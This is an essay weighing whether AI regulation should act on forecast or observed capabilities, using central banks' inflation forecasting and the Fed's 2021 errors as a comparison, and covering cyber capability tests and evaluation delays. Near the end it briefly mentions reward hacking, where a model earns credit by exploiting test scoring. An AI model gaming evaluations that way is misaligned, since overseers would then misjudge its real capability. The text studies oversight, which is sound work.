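# Should AI regulation act on forecast capabilities or observed capabilities?

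## What it means to regulate on forecasts or on observations

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what evidence should bring a rule into force. A regulator can act on a *forecast capability*, placing duties on AI developers because forecasters expect a dangerous ability to arrive. Or it can act on an *observed capability*, waiting until a test, ordinary use or an incident shows that the ability exists. The timing matters because AI systems change within months and laws usually take years. Central banks face a similar problem. A change in interest rates takes a long time to affect prices, so they set rates according to the inflation they expect.

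Suppose that in December 2025 a regulator expects AI models to give serious help to cyberattackers within a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives this forecast some support. It reports that the company was planning as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability on its internal scale. A model at that level can break into well-defended systems through flaws that nobody has yet fixed, or give real help with a stealthy intrusion into a company. On capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, OpenAI's models scored 27% in August and 76% in November.

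But such exercises mostly test single skills. As of December, no model had completed the British government's AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first success, in April 2026. So in December the regulator has a trend and an expectation, but no demonstration that a model can complete the whole attack.

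Quite a lot of useful work can start anyway, because it does not depend on which model turns out to be dangerous, or when. An American executive order of June 2026 shows where the line falls. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of federal computer systems and to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes the fixes. It gives them 60 days to build a classified test of cyber capability and to choose the result at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such a model can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners. Patching needs no model to test, but the designation does. (The whole scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing.)

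So in December 2025 the regulator can harden systems, build tests and draft rules. It has to wait until a particular model exists to identify it as dangerous, hold back its release for that reason, or check that its safeguards work. The regulator could still restrict development in December, but it would have to base the restriction on something other than a test result, such as the size of a training run or the forecast itself.

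### Triggers, lags and errors

A *capability* is what an AI system can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. The equipment affects how much capability a test reveals. The AI Security Institute let each model read and write up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt at the network attack. The best model was still improving at that limit, and the Institute expected it to get further with a larger budget. An observed capability is therefore often a lower bound on what the system can do.

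A *trigger* is the condition that brings a duty or restriction into force, and a *threshold* is the value of a measured quantity at which that condition is met. In the American order, the trigger is designation as a covered frontier model, and the threshold is whatever benchmark result the agencies choose.

The *policy lag* is the time between a problem appearing and the response taking effect. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the US Congress can take several years to act. If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a lag of *L* months. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had cut the figure to 4.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes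 the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a one-year lag, capability would grow by a factor of 2.8 on the older estimate and 5.9 on the newer one. For a response to be in force when a capability arrives, it has to start one full lag earlier, when only a forecast is available.

Regulators can make two errors. *Acting too early* means restricting something that turns out harmless, or restricting it sooner than needed (a false positive). *Acting too late* means failing to restrict something harmful in time (a false negative). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between them the "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A single rule can also combine both errors. Amodei describes this worry about the laws proposed in 2023 and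 2024, which might have added low-value paperwork while missing the main sources of risk.

### Why central banks come to mind

A central bank, such as the Bank of England or the US Federal Reserve, manages a country's money, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Many central banks have an *inflation target*, a publicly announced rate of price increase, often 2% a year. Goodhart and Pradhan's *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting* says that central banks normally adjust policy so that inflation hits the target within two years. *Inflation forecast targeting* means setting interest rates so that the forecast of inflation some quarters ahead equals the target.

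Like a central bank, an AI regulator has tools that work slowly, and AI capabilities keep changing in the meantime. The two have become more alike since the debate turned to *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing a speed, faster when security and resilience are in good shape and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Central banks make a similar choice when they set interest rates in response to inflation.

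The comparison with central banks has weak points, though. Their inflation forecasts are often quite wrong, but statistical offices publish inflation every month in an agreed unit, so a bank soon learns how large its error was. Dangerous capability has no agreed unit, which makes forecasts of it harder to check. A central bank can also move interest rates in small steps and in both directions, whereas a ban on releasing a model is closer to all-or-nothing.

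### Capability, harm and the effect of a rule

"Forecasting AI risk" can mean predicting that a model will be able to do something, that people will come to harm as a result, or that a particular rule will reduce the harm. Someone can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

The April 2026 test shows that observing a capability does not establish how much harm it will cause. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole simulated attack in three of its ten attempts, a job that the AI Security Institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so the Institute could not say from this test alone whether the model would get into a well-defended system. Forecasts of harm also depend on assumptions about defences. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from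 now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in May 2025, forecasts a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027, assuming that defensive measures lag or stay as they are. If everybody reads the warning and patches their systems, the predicted harm may not occur even if the capability develops on schedule.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), divides the path from capability to impact into three stages. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people put it into products and workflows. Finally it measurably changes the economy or national security. The gaps between stages vary widely. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT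 reached 100 million users within two months. For security dangers, the study recommends that policy respond to the capability itself, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells access to it. Policies for displaced workers can respond to observed job losses, provided that governments build the support programmes beforehand.

Forecasting a risk is separate from forecasting how a rule would change it. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model gains some hacking capability within a year, and a 25% chance of a serious attack if it does. The chance of a serious attack by this route is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. A rule that speeds up patching and halves the 25% figure lowers the total to 10%. A rule that makes developers file reports that go unread leaves it at 20%. The original forecast is the same in both cases, so it does not help regulators choose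 between the rules. Sarma and colleagues give this as one reason why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts.

Abaluck (2026), a strong advocate of forecasts, asks for predictions as exact as a betting contract in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. One example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model a year earlier without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. But Abaluck grants that such a number can show that some action is needed without showing which.

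Central banks are better placed than AI regulators to forecast the effects of their own policies. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, stresses that central banks' forecasts are conditional, which in practice means that each one assumes a path for interest rates. Staff can change that path and see how the forecast changes, using a model estimated from decades of past rate changes. An AI regulator has very little data for estimating how a 30-day delay before release would affect the number of cyberattacks.

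### What a regulator can measure, and when

*Training* is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, often written as a power of ten, such as 10^26. Large language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. After pretraining, *reinforcement learning* rewards the model for good results, which teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A *capability test* gives the model a task and scores its performance.

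These measurements become available at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins and knows the loss once pretraining is under way, but can test for most kinds of dangerous capability only when there is a working model. A rule that takes effect above a certain amount of compute, or below a certain loss, therefore uses an observed number to forecast something else. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But later development can change a model's capabilities a good deal. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a threshold set on loss alone would have treated them alike, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed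 Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

### The range from forecast to harm

Regulators can act at more than two points. In the cyber case, the earliest was a long-range forecast. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective, but that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely. A regulator who trusted this forecast would have spent money on defences and probably not restricted the models.

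Later forecasts, such as the Institute's doubling times and OpenAI's assumption about its next models, looked only months ahead, but the projected trend was still too slow. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the 4.7-month estimate.

An early warning sign is a measured result that shows partial progress toward a dangerous capability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed on average 16 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack. If a rule had set its trigger at half the steps and someone had run the test on release day, regulators would have had about two months' notice of the first complete run, which is short compared with a policy lag of years. The next observation a rule could act on is the demonstrated capability, which came in April, and the last is harm.

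The order is less tidy in practice. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real cyber operations, two months before any model finished the Institute's simulation. Weaker capabilities cause smaller harms first, and a regulator can treat those harms as evidence about what stronger capabilities will do.

A rule can also be written at one time and take effect at another, with different evidence behind each step. In an *if-then commitment*, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a test shows a certain capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that this settles who will act and how without predicting when they will need to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that, apart from the cost of the tests, such a commitment need not slow development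 until the condition is met. Somebody still has to forecast which capability will matter.

The main camps in the debate prefer different points on this range:

- Abaluck would make the forecast itself the trigger, with a pause in development when the predicted probability of disaster climbs too high.
- Supporters of pacing want to slow the most capable systems before further dangers appear, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this urgent.
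- Advocates of if-then commitments would write the response now and let a demonstrated capability set it off.
- Amodei favoured disclosure rules while the shape of the risks was unclear, and since Mythos Preview has asked for compulsory testing with power to block a release.
- The scholars behind Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) want policy to follow credible evidence and to speed up its production, though their lead author, Rishi Bommasani, notes that in economic policy a forecast can itself count as evidence.
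- The Trump administration's order of June 2026 relies on stronger defences and voluntary testing.

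## Why central banks act on inflation forecasts, and their record

Central banks act on forecasts because their main tool takes a long time to work. The American economist Milton Friedman, whose research did much to establish this delay, concluded instead that central banks should stop trying to steer the economy from month to month. Both views still have supporters, and each side found new evidence in the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

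### Long and variable lags

In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), Friedman described work with the economic historian Anna Schwartz that compared peaks in the growth of the money stock with later peaks in general business over 18 business cycles. *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015) reproduces the passage, which gives an average gap of about 16 months. The gap in individual cycles ranged from 6 to 29 months, so a central banker who knew the average still could not tell when a particular change would take effect.

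Later work upheld the basic finding. In *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, Batini and Nelson used British and American data from 1953 to 2001 and found that monetary policy takes over a year to have its peak effect on inflation. Faster information and more sophisticated financial markets do not seem to have shortened the lag much.

Friedman had worked out why this is dangerous in a 1953 essay on full-employment policy. Let *X* be the ups and downs that the economy would go through without the central bank, and *Y* the ups and downs that its policy adds. The variance of the two together is

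var(*X*) + var(*Y*) + 2*ρ* · sd(*X*) · sd(*Y*)

where sd is the standard deviation and *ρ* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. Policy steadies the economy only if *ρ* is below −sd(*Y*) / (2 · sd(*X*)). If policy causes swings half as large as the economy's own, the correlation has to be below −0.25. If the swings are equally large, it has to be below −0.5. A bank whose timing is no better than chance has a correlation of zero, so it makes the economy less stable even though it is right half the time.

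Long lags make good timing harder, since a rate rise meant for this year's boom may take effect in next year's slump. Friedman's remedy was to let the money stock grow at a fixed rate, regardless of forecasts. Cagan and Schwartz reached a similar judgement about the limits of forecasting, concluding that longer lags make it less practical to smooth out short-run swings.

Several central banks tried to set policy by the money stock. King (2025), a former governor of the Bank of England, recalls in *Inflation targets* how this failed. The link between money and spending, which had looked stable, broke down in the 1980s as governments deregulated finance. Britain and Sweden then tried fixed exchange rates and had to abandon them in 1992. They followed New Zealand and Canada, which had adopted inflation targets in 1990 and 1991. Officials now used their own judgement to set interest rates, aiming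 at inflation about 18 months to two years ahead. The banks had returned to relying on forecasts, largely because simpler guides such as the money stock and exchange rates had stopped working.

### Svensson's two equations

The theory came a few years later. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, explains the practice with a model small enough to work by hand (the final version appeared in 1997). Let *p* be the inflation rate and *i* the interest rate that the central bank sets. The *output gap*, *y*, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain, and it is negative in a slump. The difference *i* − *p* is the *real interest rate*, or what borrowing costs after allowing for inflation. Leaving out random shocks and outside influences, the model is:

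- next period's inflation = *p* + *a* · *y*
- next period's gap = *b* · *y* − *c* · (*i* − *p*)

The first equation means that an overheated economy pushes inflation up. In the second, part of today's gap carries over into the next period, and a higher real interest rate makes next period's gap smaller. The interest rate appears only in the second equation, so it changes next period's gap, which then changes inflation in the period after that. A period is about a year in Svensson's version, so a rate change takes about two years to affect inflation.

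To forecast inflation two periods ahead, take next period's inflation and add *a* times next period's gap:

two-period forecast = *p* + *a*(1 + *b*) · *y* − *ac* · (*i* − *p*)

Suppose *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. Inflation is on target at 2%, but the gap is 2%. With a real interest rate of zero, the forecast is 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 2, or 3.5%. Each percentage point added to the real rate lowers the forecast by half a point, so the bank needs a real rate of 3% to bring the forecast back to 2%. With inflation at 2%, that means an interest rate of 5%, so the bank has to tighten sharply even though observed inflation is on target.

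If the bank waits until it sees inflation above 2%, it acts one period late. The table compares a bank that acts at once with one that keeps the real rate at zero for one period and then applies the same reasoning.

| Period | Real rate, acting at once | Gap | Inflation | Real rate, waiting | Gap | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 3 |
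| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Inflation reaches 3% in period 1 either way, because nothing the bank does in period 0 can affect it. But the bank that waits has another period of high inflation, at 3.5%, and then a deeper slump, with output 3% below its sustainable level instead of 2%. It also ends up raising rates further. This is the basic case for acting on a forecast, and it depends on the forecast being right. If the gap had been zero in period 0, the early rate rise would have caused an unnecessary slump.

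Setting the two-period forecast equal to the target and solving for the real interest rate gives the bank's rule:

*i* − *p* = (*p* − target) / (*ac*) + ((1 + *b*) / *c*) · *y*

With the numbers above, the real rate should be twice the excess of inflation over target, plus 1.5 times the output gap. This rule uses only current data. Svensson explains that the bank responds to current inflation, which it is too late to change, because it helps to predict future inflation. The rule has the same form as a well-known rule proposed by the American economist John Taylor in 1993, which also sets the interest rate from current inflation and the output gap.

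Acting on forecasts and acting on observations are therefore less different than they sound. *A Reform Roadmap for the Fed's Task Forces* (Kedia, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) tie its interest rate to observed inflation and economic slack, so that policy no longer depends on officials' forecasts. On Svensson's algebra, the rule's coefficients would still contain a forecast, fixed when they were chosen, and it would go wrong if the economy's behaviour changed. Kedia's better argument is that a published rule imposes discipline by making departures visible. A Cato comparison also found that several common rules have fairly similar effects, so sticking to one may matter more than getting the numbers exactly right.

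Svensson also acknowledges that acting on a forecast cannot prevent every miss, because shocks that arrive after the bank sets its rate but before the rate takes effect will push inflation off target however good the policy was. A bank that also cares about output should return inflation to target more slowly. In the example, hitting 2% as soon as possible means swinging the output gap from +2 to −2 in a single period, which many central bankers would consider too disruptive.

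### Uncertain effects and mismeasured gaps

The example assumed that the bank knows exactly what its interest rate does. In *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967), William Brainard, a Yale economist, asked how a policymaker should act without that knowledge. Suppose that a one-point rise in the real rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points on average, but that the true figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The larger the move, the more this uncertainty spreads out the results. To minimise the expected squared miss, the bank should multiply its move by

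*m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

where *m* is the average effect and *s* its standard deviation. Here that comes to 0.8. The bank should set a real rate of 2.4% instead of 3% and accept an inflation forecast of 2.3%. If the standard deviation were as large as the average effect, the bank should do only half as much.

In Brainard's model, a bank that is unsure how strongly its policy will affect inflation should still act in period 0, only less. People sometimes misread this as an argument for waiting. Uncertainty about where inflation is heading anyway does not change the best move, so long as the forecast is right on average. Brainard also showed that the result can change when the uncertain effect of policy is correlated with other shocks, and later researchers found cases, such as uncertainty about how long inflation persists, in which the bank should do more.

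Errors also arise at an earlier step, when policymakers estimate the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. They have to estimate it because nobody can observe sustainable output. Athanasios Orphanides, an economist who worked at the Fed and later ran Cyprus's central bank, went back to the figures that American officials had in the 1970s and found that the officials had badly overestimated the economy's spare capacity. A sensible policy rule using those figures would have recommended interest rates much too low for the inflation that followed. In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), Orphanides and Simon van Norden found that later revisions to American gap estimates were about as large as the gaps themselves. The estimates were especially poor around turning points, when mistakes do the most damage.

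In the worked example, a bank that measures the gap as zero when it is really 2% would leave the real rate at zero. It would expect inflation of 2% but get 3.5%. The bank would have followed the rule correctly and used only present data, but those data were wrong.

The problem has not gone away. Warsh, the Fed's current chair, says in his speech *In Our Time* (2026) that officials observe economic activity but can only infer what is happening to supply. Even activity is hard to measure quickly. In October 2026, Warsh reported that statisticians had revised American growth in the first half of the year from 1.8% to 2.4% (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Kedia gives a larger example from the labour market, where a preliminary revision in September 2025 removed 911,000 jobs from the count for March 2025.

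### The Fed decides to wait for outcomes

Mismeasurement can also make a central bank act too early, and this worry shaped the Fed's policy before the pandemic. Between December 2015 and December 2018, the Fed raised its interest rate from near zero to a range of 2.25% to 2.5%, partly because it expected falling unemployment to raise inflation. Inflation stayed slightly below the 2% target for most of that period. Officials kept lowering their estimates of the unemployment rate the economy could sustain, from about 5.5% in 2012 to 4.1% in 2020. In hindsight, unemployment could fall further than they had thought without causing high inflation.

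In August 2020 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, revised its statement of strategy in response. After long periods of inflation below 2%, it would now aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. It would also respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level rather than "deviations", so low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise rates.

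The Committee's guidance a month later went further. Romer and Romer (2026), in *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, give the wording. The Committee expected to keep rates near zero until employment had reached its assessment of the maximum, inflation had risen to 2%, and inflation was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. Most of this is a condition on observed outcomes, with a modest forecast attached. (Whether a central bank should make promises of this kind is a separate argument.)

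Inflation rose within months. By March 2021 prices were 2.7% higher than a year earlier, and inflation stayed well above 2% from then on. The Committee held rates at 0% to 0.25% until March 2022. It also kept buying $120 billion of bonds a month, which pushes down longer-term interest rates, and did not begin to slow the purchases until November 2021.

The Fed's quarterly *Summary of Economic Projections* records what officials expected at the time. These are the median projections made during 2021 for inflation over 2022 and for the Fed's interest rate at the end of that year:

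| Date of projection | Inflation in 2022 | Interest rate, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| June 2021 | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| September 2021 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| December 2021 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Outcome | nearly 6% | 4.4% |

Even the December projection, made a couple of weeks before 2022 began, was more than three percentage points too low. The interest-rate projection was further off, mostly because officials had to respond to inflation they had not expected. They raised rates by 0.75 points at four consecutive meetings in 2022, and by a total of 5.25 points by July 2023.

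The Committee revised its strategy again in August 2025, removing the word "shortfalls" and the plan to make up for past low inflation. It still accepts that employment can run above estimates of its maximum without necessarily threatening price stability. But Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said in the accompanying speech that pre-emptive action "would likely be warranted" if a tight labour market or other factors put price stability at risk. He also denied that the 2020 wording had promised to give up pre-emption. So the Fed had moved most of the way back to acting on expected inflation, but kept some of its doubts about the employment estimates used in the forecast.

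### Framework, forecast or supply?

Economists still disagree about why the Fed was late, and their explanations point to different remedies. If officials were late because a rule made them wait, the Fed should rely more on forecasts, but if they were late because the forecasts were wrong, it should probably rely on them less.

Romer and Romer give a good deal of weight to the Fed's own choices in explaining its slow response to inflation. They read the minutes of its meetings in order and compared each decision with the forecasts available at the time. In their account, officials ignored rising inflation partly because of the guidance they had given. They also feared a return to very low inflation, saw large benefits in a hot labour market, and believed it would have little effect on prices. Mistaken forecasts played a part too, but even those showed inflation above target for an extended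 period and unemployment well below its sustainable rate, so Romer and Romer conclude that leaving rates alone for so long was unreasonable. Warsh cites their paper and agrees that the guidance may well have slowed the response.

The Committee's wording supports them. In December 2021 it acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2% for some time, but it still expected to hold rates near zero until the employment condition was also met. Officials had required both outcomes to be observed before they raised rates, so the timing depended on employment, the slower of the two.

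Forecast error seems a better explanation for the first half of 2021. In June the median official expected inflation of 2.1% the following year, which was roughly what the new strategy called for. Private forecasters did no better. Romer and Romer found essentially no systematic difference between the Fed's projections and those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2021 onwards. King suggests that so many institutions made the same mistake because the standard models assumed people would expect inflation to return to target whatever the central bank did. Such a model tends to forecast a return to 2% after any shock.

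The third explanation is that the shocks came from supply. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, attributed most of the early rise to energy prices, food prices and shortages. They found that the tight labour market contributed little at first, but expected its effects to last longer. A central bank can arguably ignore a shortage that will clear within a year, because a rate rise would take effect after prices had settled. But to do so, it has to forecast how long the shortage will last. Romer and Romer recommend that central banks ignore one-off disturbances but respond to inflation that threatens to persist, whether it began with demand or supply.

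The problem was widespread, which makes it difficult to blame the American framework. The Bank of England had no policy of making up for past low inflation, and it first raised rates in December 2021, three months before the Fed, yet British inflation still peaked at 11.1%. The European Central Bank (ECB) started raising rates in July 2022, and inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6%. The comparison is rough because Europe had a much worse energy shock than the United States.

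The lag limits how much any of these explanations can account for. If policy takes over a year to have its full effect, the Fed had to act by early 2021 to make a large difference to inflation in early 2022. Abandoning its guidance in autumn 2021 would have lowered the peak only a little. In early 2021 the Fed saw no reason in its forecasts to tighten. It might have tightened sooner under a simple rule based on observed inflation, which was already above target in March but which officials discounted because of the forecasts. Officials lost time by waiting for employment to recover and by trusting a forecast over observed inflation, so 2021 does not show that central banks should always put forecasts ahead of observations.

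The opposite kind of mistake may have followed. The Fed began to cut rates in September 2024 because it forecast that inflation was nearly back on target. By August 2026 inflation was 3.7%, and Warsh counted 65 months of elevated inflation. Romer and Romer think that officials had lost sight of how long inflation had already been too high. (The war with Iran and new tariffs have also raised prices since, so the early cuts are only part of the story.)

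### The Bank of England and the ECB

The Bank of England's forecasts went wrong in much the same way. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at around 5% in April 2022. Inflation reached 9% that April and kept rising until October. The Bank asked Bernanke to review its forecasting, and his review appeared in April 2024 as *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*.

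Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. His larger criticisms were that staff were using out-of-date software and a main economic model with serious shortcomings, and had to adjust the model's results using their own judgement. This left them less time to study why a forecast had failed. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including better models and a regular study of past errors. He also advised the Bank to drop its *fan charts*, which showed a central forecast surrounded by bands of probability, and to publish alternative scenarios, such as what it would do if energy prices stayed high or workers demanded larger pay rises.

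A central forecast gives officials a number to aim at, while a set of scenarios shows them which assumption their policy depends on most and what signs would indicate that the assumption has failed. Scenarios are probably more useful to a body that cannot predict shocks.

Coroneo formally evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts and found that, even with the large errors of recent years, they were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. A forecast can beat simple methods and still miss by several points when other forecasts miss too. But the finding is a reason not to discard the Bank's forecasts, since any replacement would have to be more accurate, and the usual candidates were not.

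The end of a long inflation forecast will almost always look reassuring, because the forecast includes the central bank's own future policy and the bank presumably plans to hit its target. Romer and Romer note that a very distant forecast is therefore likely to show inflation on target whatever is happening now. They use forecasts about a year ahead, which is far enough for temporary noise to fade but not so far that inflation is assumed to be back on target.

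The ECB reacted to its own errors by giving current data a formal role. In December 2021 its staff and those of the euro area's national central banks forecast inflation of 3.2% for 2022, and it came in at 8.4%. Since 2023 the ECB has based its decisions on three things:

- the outlook for inflation, which is a forecast
- the behaviour of underlying inflation, which leaves out volatile items such as energy and food
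- the strength with which earlier rate changes are reaching banks, borrowers and spending.

The last two are largely checks on the forecast. If staff predict that inflation will fall to 2% but underlying inflation stays at 5%, officials have a reason to doubt the prediction before the two years are up. The ECB added in its 2025 strategy review that it would consider the risks around the most likely path, using scenarios where appropriate.

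How a bank combines the two kinds of evidence makes a large difference. In July 2021 the ECB said it would raise rates only when its forecast showed inflation durably at 2% and underlying inflation had also made enough progress. Requiring both guards against acting too early but causes delay. The three-part approach lets officials act on strong evidence from one source while the others remain unclear, but it makes their decisions harder for outsiders to predict.

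### Where the Fed stands in 2026

The Fed is now reconsidering these questions. Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, announced five task forces in June. The Federal Reserve's *Task Forces* (2026) lists their subjects as communications, the Fed's bond holdings, data, productivity and jobs, and inflation frameworks. The inflation task force is to revisit how the Fed understands and responds to the causes of inflation. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) calls the overall effort the most consequential review of American monetary policy since at least 2012, when the Fed adopted its formal inflation target. Kedia thinks this review should have taken place in 2025, when the Fed revised its language without seriously reexamining how it sets policy.

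According to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026), Warsh expected to hear the task forces' early views in the autumn and hoped most of them would finish by the end of the year. As of early December, they had published no findings. The 2% inflation target is not in question for now, since Warsh calls it "a firm, fixed target".

Warsh's own position does not fit neatly on either side, because he thinks policy should look forward but calls accuracy in economic forecasting "still just an aspiration". He dislikes announcing future decisions and does not think economists understand the economy well enough to rely on a simple formula. Officials would therefore have to decide at each meeting, using better and more timely data if they can get it.

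The Committee's recent decisions show how much room this leaves for disagreement, even among members with the same data and the same target. In July 2026 most members chose to wait for new information. Semafor's *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics* reported the most dissents since 1970 and a continuing split over whether the inflation would pass on its own, which was also the question in 2021. In September the Fed raised rates for the first time in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). In October it held them at 3.75% to 4%, again to gather more information. Two members wanted another rise, according to Gioino's *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026).

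### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Central banks have had a long time to learn how their tool works. Friedman and Schwartz had 18 cycles to study, and Batini and Nelson had almost half a century of data from two countries. With these records, economists can estimate the coefficients in Svensson's equations and their uncertainty, then apply Brainard's correction. They can also check a forecast against simple alternatives, as Coroneo did. An AI regulator has no such record, and even its estimates of the trend are recent. The AI Security Institute sharply revised its estimate of the doubling time within three months.

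Central banks' experience with forecasting is not a good reason to expect it to work for AI. Despite all its data, the Fed made an inflation projection for 2022 just before the year began that was off by more than three percentage points.

Central banks also have an agreed target. Officials who forecast 3.5% inflation know to tighten because the target is 2%. If the target were 4%, the same forecast would be a reason to loosen. No government has adopted an equivalent figure for AI. Even for hacking ability, the target is unlikely to be zero, because a model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who patch the software. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, a regulator would not know whether to impose a restriction until somebody decided how much risk is acceptable.

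The difference in instruments is just as large. When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, the Fed cut rates by half a point and then by a full point 12 days later. It can reverse a mistaken change at its next regular meeting, usually six or seven weeks away, although it will be too late to prevent some of the effects. This makes acting on a doubtful forecast much less risky. An AI regulator that wrongly lets a company publish a model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run it, cannot get the copies back. If the regulator wrongly blocks a useful model for a year, it can lift the ban, but patients or firms that needed the model will have gone without it for that year. Reporting duties, tests and short delays before release are more like interest rates, because an agency can tighten or relax them as evidence arrives.

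The lag in AI policy also comes at a different stage from the lag in monetary policy. Cagan and Schwartz describe a short delay before the reserves the Fed supplies to banks change the money stock, and a long delay before that change affects the economy. A central bank can do little about the long delay, so it has to forecast. In AI policy, much of the delay comes while legislators argue over a rule, and an order to hold back a release could work the same day. If a legislature authorizes an agency in advance to issue such orders, it can cut years from the lag, and the agency can then wait for better evidence before issuing one.

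## Waiting for observed capability: tests, their limits and the delay before rules apply

Suppose a law lets an agency hold back any model that tests show to be capable of a serious cyberattack. The agency still has to gather the evidence. A developer trains the model, evaluators test it, and the agency compares the result with a threshold before it can hold the model back. Every step takes time, and at most of these steps the developer knows more than the agency does.

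### From training run to duty

Training a leading model usually takes months, and outsiders may not know that it is under way. The developer tests unfinished versions during training. Unless a law provides otherwise, it also decides who else may test the model before release.

Outside testing of an AI model by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first connect the model to a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps, and adjust the setup on a small practice set of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could finish in a day, but the software breaks or the tasks need fixing. Reviewers also have to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns credit by exploiting the scoring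 instead of doing the task.

Test results can be published weeks after a model is announced or released. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its public chart about two weeks after the model's release in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic announced it in April. In mid-2026 the page still listed GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as recent models without a measurement. METR has limited staff and can skip a model, but a regulator whose rule depends on the test needs a result for every model the rule might cover.

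When the agency judges the result, it may have to rely on evidence that it cannot publish or even see. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. A government agency could demand the full version in confidence, as bank supervisors do. Some questions would still remain, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

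Only after this does the duty apply, perhaps within a day if the agency already has the authority.

### What a time horizon measures

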